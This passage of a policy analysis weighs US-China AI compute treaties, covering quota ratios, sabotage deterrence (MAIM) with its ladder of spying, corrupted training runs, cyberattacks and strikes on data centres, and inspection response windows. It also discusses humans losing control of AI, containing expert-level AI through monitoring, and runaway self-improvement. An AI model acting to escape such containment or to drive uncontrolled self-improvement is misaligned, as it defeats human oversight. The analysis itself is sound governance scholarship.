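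If Graylin is right, the ratio and the AI that the cap would rule out are both harmless, so both states would be giving up economic growth to avoid something that wasn't going to happen. He recommends narrower export controls, not a cap, and discusses risks that both countries face.

But a lead can be temporary and still decisive. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, which was long enough to use it if the country had been willing to. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, but concludes that the contest for advantage will continue and that the United States should stay ahead. In Sytsma's simulations, an income gap could also become enormous without any single breakthrough.

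Anthropic and Graylin disagree over how quickly armed forces can use new AI. Anthropic thinks a state could field a new capability within weeks. Graylin writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model, and cites reports that it used a 20-month-old model to plan recent operations against Iran. He thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. Both could be right, since they are describing different countries. In that case, the American military advantage would be smaller than the compute ratio suggests, and Washington might fear equal quotas more than China would fear unequal ones.

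### What Beijing has said

In public, Chinese officials have talked more about shared risks than about an American lead. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). After the September summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

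These statements are consistent with a government that fears losing control of AI, but also with one that fears American dominance and won't say so because that would show Washington how valuable its lead is. China's ministries opposed new American rules of 16 November on remote access to advanced chips, which suggests that Beijing cares about compute, but a government would oppose such rules for economic reasons too.

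Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University, expected the dialogue to cover AI's effects on society, such as youth employment. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, he suggested that discussing difficult subjects like chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. That could work for an exchange of safety practices, but negotiators of a compute treaty would have to discuss chips and safety together.

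The two governments have found it easier to agree on principles than on levels. Scott Bessent said after Shenzhen that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two sides would even have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other through the planned incident channel. They could at least base that threshold on past incidents, whereas nobody has yet seen AI at the decisive level.

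### Sabotage without an agreed trigger

States might also restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through AI would sabotage the project. It might start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training run, then use cyberattacks against cooling systems or power plants. If these failed, it might bomb the data centres or threaten other targets. A state that expected this response would have little reason to make the bid.

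Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the situation between the major powers and doesn't require lengthy treaty negotiations. Rivals still need to know which projects would provoke an attack, however. In their account, a state can expect to lose a project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the most worried government sets the limit for everyone.

A rival deciding whether to sabotage a project makes a calculation similar to the one for signing a treaty. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the project led to a decisive edge, and 10 through retaliation and lost trade if it sabotaged the project. If sabotage always works, the rival attacks once it puts the chance of a decisive edge above 10%. If sabotage works only half the time, it attacks above 20%. Now suppose the project is American, and China puts the chance at 25% while the United States puts it at 2%.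 China attacks in either case, but the United States goes ahead without expecting an attack and treats it as unprovoked. If the two countries had been negotiating a treaty, the same disagreement might only have ended the talks.

A compute treaty could provide the missing trigger if both states agreed to leave projects below the ceiling alone. But a state that thought the ceiling was too high would still be tempted to sabotage a project the treaty allowed.

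#### The critics

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that deterrence needs a line that a state must cross before it can do what its rival fears. The rival must be able to see when that happens, and both sides must understand where the line is. AI development makes all three conditions difficult to meet. For example, a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. Since progress comes in small steps, a state could approach the line without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act.

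A foreign government also has to judge its rival's models from a distance. It could threaten sabotage unless the rival allows inspections, but MIRI considers this circular because the government would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney likewise argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks the clear red lines and visibility that made nuclear deterrence effective.

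Some critics doubt the danger itself. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites the premise behind MAIM as an example of hype about military AI. A government that shared these doubts would see little reason to expect sabotage and might be unprepared if a more frightened rival attacked.

#### The reply

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name a specific trigger, a large fleet of AI systems that designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. They say that under most projections such a fleet would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If that trigger proved too late, inspections could help states enforce earlier limits.

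They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. If states misunderstood each other, early and limited sabotage could show that one of them had gone too far.

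A vague threat can work against an act that states can easily avoid, as the power grid example shows. No country has to come close to destroying its rival's grid in the normal course of business. But AI companies move closer to automated research whenever they improve a model's programming, so they can't keep well away from the line. Courts can decide what is reasonable when people disagree, but no court could settle such a dispute between the United States and China. Limited sabotage would send a signal, but the victim might read it as the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and want states to explain in advance how they would escalate.

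The two sides are closer on what to do next. MIRI wants limits that apply much earlier and are easier to monitor, such as limits on chip production or on concentrating compute in data centres, and these resemble a compute cap. States would still need to agree on how early the limits should apply.

### When catastrophe threatens both

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the weaker state would be safe without a treaty, so it left out the risk of an unrestrained race. Lieshout criticised Grieco for a similar omission. If China thinks such a race gives the United States a 20% chance of gaining a decisive edge, a treaty that reduces the chance to 8% is worth 5 + 100 × (0.20 − 0.08), or 17, to China. China should then sign, even though 8% is above the earlier limit of 5%.

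This doesn't help to persuade the stronger state, which would be giving up its chance of winning. A danger to both states could persuade both. Let c be the amount by which the treaty reduces the probability of a catastrophe that costs each state 100. If the weaker state would otherwise be safe from its rival, the treaty is worth

5 + 100c − 100p

With p at 8%, the weaker state signs if it thinks the treaty would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 3 percentage points. This cut is c. A government can sign without being convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe. If it puts the chance at 10% and thinks the treaty would halve it, c is 5 points and the deal is a net gain of 2 points.

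Now suppose the stronger state also gains 5 from the treaty, but gives up a 20% chance of an edge worth 40. Without the risk of catastrophe, the treaty would leave it 3 worse off. With the same reduction in risk, it is 2 better off. Shared fear of catastrophe can therefore lead both states to accept the ratio even though they still disagree about the decisive level.

One objection is that a ceiling high enough for one state to dominate the other may also be too high to prevent a catastrophe. The treaty would then reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the ceiling was safe. If p is 8%, this lowers the value of the reduction from 5 to 4.6, so the weaker state still signs. The objection matters much more if p is large.

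A more serious problem is that governments may fear their rival more than catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A 1% chance of catastrophe is more than 3,000 times that limit. If the weaker state counts domination as a loss of 200 and catastrophe as a loss of 100, the treaty is worth 5 + 5 − 16, or −6, to that state, and it refuses again.

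It is hard to tell how large either government thinks the risk is. Trump told the APEC meeting that AI was almost entirely positive but had some negative aspects that needed great care, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent has said that talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, Yeni Şafak reports. Both governments have reason to fear these risks, but they can respond with incident channels, safety tests and restrictions on who may use the most capable models. A government that thinks these measures are enough will set c close to zero for a compute cap, and whether it signs will again depend on the ratio.

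## Safety margins and ceilings raised in steps

Two governments that disagree about the decisive level could still sign a treaty if its ceiling were low enough to satisfy both. Suppose one government puts the decisive level at 20 on an imaginary scale of AI capability, and the other puts it at 40. A ceiling of 10 would leave a safety margin of 10 below the first estimate and 30 below the second. But both countries would give up the benefits they could safely have had from AI between 10 and 20.

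They could also start with a low ceiling and raise it together as they learn more. Two published designs resemble these alternatives, though both are mainly meant to keep humans in control of AI, not to make unequal quotas acceptable.

### A ceiling meant to stay low

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The draft treaty in their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the four training limits compared earlier. Further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse.

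Proponents of this cap would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict it before training, so they base the limit on models that already exist. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They don't expect models trained with a third of that compute to be dangerous with current methods, and setting the limit there leaves some room for methods to improve. If the limit is too low, people lose some useful AI, but if it is too high, the result could be a catastrophe. They describe their figures as guesses that need more study.

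The post-training limit deals with models that developers trained before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty can't take these models back, but it can limit how much people improve them.

The real ceiling would therefore be the best AI that existed when the treaty began, plus whatever the permitted post-training could add. As models improve, the safety margin shrinks while governments wait to sign, even if the draft's limit stays at 10^24 FLOP. In mid-2025 the ceiling was probably well below the decisive level, but this is less certain now that OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra meets its definition of critical cyber capability. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, a treaty has to control how people run models as well as how they train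 them, which requires more intrusive inspections.

The draft also sets no cap on chip stocks. Owners would keep their chips in monitored buildings, and factories could make more as long as inspectors tracked the new chips. The United States would keep its best models and about seven times as many chips as China to run them on. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their plan's drawbacks, but the rules would preserve much of that lead. The two countries would, however, have the same training limits and the same power to block each other's training runs.

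#### Changing the figure

A technical body would propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

Requiring both countries to agree to any change in the limit stops either from raising it alone, but it also lets either block the reductions that better training methods would make necessary. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, two years of deadlock would have the same effect as raising the limit ninefold.

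The draft therefore bans research that would make AI more capable and requires permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only approved methods. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

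The limit on unmonitored chips illustrates the argument for the ban. A private owner could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside the monitored buildings. These chips would need an estimated two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is too slow to be practical. If training methods became nine times more efficient, the owner could get the same result in less than three months.

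#### What the low ceiling costs

Both countries might have to do without more capable general AI for decades. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but industry and financial markets would still suffer. Inspections might leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could misuse the power to track researchers and chips.

Scher and colleagues reduced these burdens by letting people keep their chips and continue using existing AI. But this makes a breakout much faster. In a breakout, a country leaves a cap or secretly breaks it to advance past the ceiling. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. If it still had 100,000 H100s, it could pass 10^24 FLOP in about three hours, at the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume. Their draft relies on inspections and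 the threat of sanctions or sabotage to prevent this. Keeping the chips in known buildings would at least make them easier to disable.

### A ceiling that rises for both states

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, allows much more capable AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China sign an agreement in the late 2020s and then raise a shared ceiling. In the mid-2030s they pause at "top-expert-dominating AI", which matches the best human experts but is cheaper and faster. They resume only when they think they can make superintelligence safe.

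Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explains the plan's four principles in an interview recorded that month, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would prevent AI from rapidly automating its own improvement, and developers would publish how they train their models. Companies in many countries could then catch up. Finally, progress should be reversible, so each state would be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed.

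The plan also limits economic growth to one doubling a year, which is very loose by ordinary standards. Governments would enforce the limit by issuing tradable compute permits. In the scenario, output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons not to stretch the plan over many decades. First, treaties collapse. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last American-Russian arms treaty expired in 2026. Second, inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a state secretly using those chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have to control both problems for much longer.

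#### Whether the pause comes early enough

Plan A would probably pause AI above the decisive level. In the worst case, the test set out earlier, one state would have millions or billions of AI experts designing weapons and running factories while the other was still using AI from the late 2020s. It is hard to see how the second state would be safe.

The plan pauses when AI matches the best humans because humans might still be able to control it at that level. According to Astral Codex Ten, guarded data centres and constant monitoring could contain such AI even if it wasn't fully trustworthy, but wouldn't contain superintelligence. The pause therefore leaves a margin before humans lose control of AI, but not before one state could dominate the other.

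Plan A instead protects the two states from each other by keeping them roughly level. Both raise the ceiling at the same time, developers publish their methods, and people everywhere can use the resulting AI. The limits on growth are necessary because a state could fall dangerously far behind even with equally good AI, as the earlier example of two growing economies showed.

The compute ratio also changes under Plan A, according to the figures in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's compute and China has 8%. By 2040 their shares are 35% and 20%, so the ratio has fallen from 10:1 to 1.75:1. In the contest model, attack becomes worthwhile once m, which measures how effectively AI turns compute into victory, exceeds about 0.37 at the first ratio and about 1.5 at the second. Plan A is therefore a weak precedent for accepting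 unequal quotas, because most of the inequality disappears before the pause ends.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the features most attractive to China are also the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. China would get access to American methods, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. But if the United States kept a decisive advantage, Beijing would see the treaty as containment.

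The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at between 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects an American slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones.

#### If the deal breaks down

Forethought mainly criticizes Plan A for limiting software while letting chips accumulate. It calculates that the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year before the deal could then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, which would be too fast for inspectors who needed several days to detect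 a violation.

Each state has to be able to destroy the other's new data centres. The United States would therefore build its centres in Mongolia and China would build its centres in Canada, so that each could attack the other's centres without attacking its home territory. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted permission.

Forethought doubts that a government would use this power. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it expects retaliation, but in Plan A a government that catches its rival cheating is supposed to strike even though it expects to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. The cheater could also copy its new models elsewhere before losing its data centres.

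China would have another reason to hesitate. Both countries would keep their older chips in storage, so if they destroyed all the new data centres, the compute ratio would return to about 10 to 1 and China would lose the near-equality that had made the deal attractive. An American government that regretted that near-equality might see some benefit in a breakdown, although it would lose far more compute in absolute terms.

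Forethought suggests instead halting the growth of compute first and letting capability rise slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would find it much harder to destroy chips they had come to depend on. But better software can leak to secret projects, and researchers may find the reasoning of a small model with sophisticated methods harder to follow than that of a large model with simple ones. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, and still supports the basic idea of Plan A.

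A comment below the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a similar version, which would restrict chip supply and might gain 15 to 30 years. In the same discussion, the project says a longer halt, which it calls Plan S, might be better than its main plan.

### How much time a margin gives

A state's response window is the time between the start of a rival's breakout and the moment the rival's lead becomes decisive. The window must be long enough for the state to notice the breakout and respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this window changes during a pause, using Plan A as a test case.

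In Gan's example, a state gets 2.5 if both states keep to the pause and 1 if both race. A state that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, but only 1 if the rival does and starts racing again. If the chance of detection is 32%, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, about the same as keeping to the pause. A lower chance of detection makes cheating worthwhile.

Inspectors are more likely to find a violation in time if the window is longer or if governments spend more on inspections. But each state gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't spend more than that. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 pays for inspections that would take 18 months on average to detect a violation and have a 32% chance of detecting one within 6.9 months. If the window is shorter than 6.9 months, the agreement fails because adequate inspections would cost more than the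 agreement is worth.

This is a low standard of safety, because a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that rate to 10% with the same inspections, a government would need a window of about 41 months.

#### When the rivals are equal

If both states have equally good AI, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead, so the length of the window depends on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. Gan measures this lead by the amount of research that a full-speed programme could do in the first Δ months after the pause began. In his example, the speed of research doubles every 12 months, so d months into the pause the window is:

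Window = 12 × log₂(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) / 2^(d/12))

At the start of the pause, the window equals Δ. If Δ is 12 months, then after a year the window has fallen to 12 × log₂(1.5), or about 7 months. The agreement lasts until the window falls below 6.9 months.

| Decisive lead (Δ) | Window at start | Window after 12 months | Window after 24 months | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | Never starts |
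| 9 months | 9.0 months | 5.1 months | 2.7 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 11.2 months | 6.5 months | Month 22.8 |

The window shrinks because chip factories keep working while training stops. Gan assumes that the total stock of compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of that stock. A state that cheats after two years has 16 times as much compute as at the start and can do research four times as fast. Its best declared model hasn't changed, so a rival that looked only at models would miss the growing danger.

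An adequate margin therefore depends on how long the treaty lasts and how fast compute grows. Suppose the window has to stay above 6.9 months for five years, the length of Plan A's pause. At Gan's growth rate, a decisive lead would have to take about 23 years of research at the speed possible when the pause began. Forethought's figures imply that compute grows only about 1.6-fold a year during Plan A's pause, in which case the same formula gives about two years. If governments froze the stock of compute, 6.9 months would be enough however long the treaty lasted.

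A training cap creates a safety margin, but without a limit on chip stocks, the time needed to cross that margin keeps falling. This is a strong argument for combining a training cap with a stock cap. Neither the MIRI draft nor Plan A freezes the stock of chips.

#### How much the assumptions matter

Gan's main example has a leader and a follower that has less compute and is six months behind. Their agreement can last until month 18.9. Halving the assumed cost of inspections extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from ever starting. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement can last only until month 10.9. Gan calls the example illustrative and says no evidence supports the values he gives to survival and strategic control.

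The treaty's other terms also affect how long it can last. If both countries commit to the same safety research, cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable, and the main agreement can last until month 25.5.

The results are especially sensitive to the danger of a race. The main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both states race, while Gan's simulation of the wider scenario uses 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered a violation would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to respond isn't credible. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to work, but the agreement can last only until month 10.4. With a 28% chance of catastrophe, cooperation is worth less, and the agreement fails almost immediately.

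Negotiators can't use these dates to predict how long a real treaty would last. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that governments can't renegotiate. The more general result, that growing compute shortens the time to respond, is much more reliable because it doesn't depend on the payoffs.

### Whether equal compute reassures both states

In the contest model, more equal quotas make attacking less worthwhile for the stronger state, but Gan's model shows that they can also make a secret advance by the weaker state more dangerous.

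In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying it. Copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A follower that starts equally far behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research needs only 4.4 months. Deterring this faster follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which costs more than the agreement is worth in Gan's example, so the agreement can't start.

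If China and the United States had the same quota, China would have less reason to fear an American attack, but the United States would have less time to respond if China cheated. American officials might therefore be reluctant to give up their lead even if they had no intention of using it against China.

More equal compute has an advantage in Gan's model too, because it would probably make the two states' prospects in a race more equal. If the leader expects to gain 60% of strategic control in a renewed race, the agreement can last only until month 2.9, but it can last until month 18.9 if each state expects half. A follower with poor prospects gains less by cooperating, so it is more tempted to cheat. Gan changes compute and prospects separately, so his results don't show which effect would be stronger if both changed together.

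Cheaper inspections would help in either case. Halving their cost would cut the minimum window from 6.9 months to about 3.5. That is less than the 4.4 months a follower with equal compute needs to catch up, so the agreement could start. Governments that want more equal quotas therefore have a particular reason to invest in inspection technology first.

### Quotas that converge as the ceiling rises

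A treaty could also begin with unequal quotas and make them more equal each time governments raised the ceiling. Plan A's compute shares move toward equality, but neither Forethought's nor Kokotajlo's description of the plan includes a rule tying the ratio between quotas to the ceiling.

The contest model gives a simple version of such a rule. When the stronger state's losses from war would equal a fifth of what is at stake, the highest safe ratio is (7/3)^(1/m). Raising the ceiling increases m, so the permitted ratio must fall. The last column of the table shows how long the smaller state would need to catch up at each ratio, calculated with Gan's formula, if it starts six months behind, doesn't copy the leader, and cheats at the start of the pause.

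| m at the ceiling | Highest safe ratio | Time the smaller state needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 7.2 to 1 | 10.0 months |
| 0.6 | 4.1 to 1 | 8.1 months |
| 0.8 | 2.9 to 1 | 7.0 months |
| 1.0 | 2.3 to 1 | 6.4 months |
| 1.5 | 1.8 to 1 | 5.7 months |

When m is at most about 0.8, a ratio can be equal enough to protect the smaller state and still leave the larger state the 6.9 months it needs in Gan's example. At higher ceilings, no ratio does both. If inspections cost half as much, there is enough time at the start of the pause in every row. Under these assumptions, governments could raise the ceiling a little with today's inspections, but would need cheaper ones to raise it much further. Both models are too simple for the exact figures to mean much.

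#### Making the promise credible

The smaller state would have to trust a promise of more compute later. The rule gives it some protection, because it could refuse to raise the ceiling until it received its larger quota. The larger state would then have to accept a lower ratio to get better AI. If it preferred to keep its lead, both states would stay at a ceiling where that lead was less dangerous, and neither would need to destroy the other's data centres to return to a safer position.

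The larger state would also take a risk at each step, because the smaller state might keep the extra compute it gained from a lower ratio and then block the higher ceiling. Small steps would limit what either side could lose. For example, lowering the ratio from 7.2:1 to 6:1 would increase China's quota from 10 units to 12 if the American quota stayed at 72.

Raising China's quota would increase total compute and shorten the response window. Governments could avoid this by cutting the American quota by the same amount. A transfer of 2 units would leave the United States with 70 and China with 12, a ratio of about 5.8 to 1. But Washington would be giving up chips to strengthen a rival, which would be much harder to defend at home than allowing the rival to grow.

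#### What could go wrong

Congressman John Moolenaar has demanded a lead of at least ten to one, which suggests that a schedule ending near parity would face strong opposition. Forethought's other main worry about Plan A is that China has an industrial advantage and could become dominant if the United States lost its compute lead and the two countries then raced. It wants to explore versions of the plan that keep more of the present balance. A converging treaty would move away from that balance, although a schedule that stopped at three to one might be a compromise.

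Governments would also need to estimate m before each step, and no test can measure it. Raising the ceiling in steps would help somewhat, because inspectors could study AI at one ceiling before governments approved the next. They could check whether defenders had kept up with attackers and whether armed forces were using the new systems as expected. This evidence would be more useful for judging a small increase in capability than a large one.

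Governments would still have trouble correcting a ceiling that proved too high. They could restore the old quotas and shut down the new models, but they couldn't make researchers forget how to build them, and a state might keep a secret copy of a model. Each increase therefore has to leave enough margin to allow for misjudgment.
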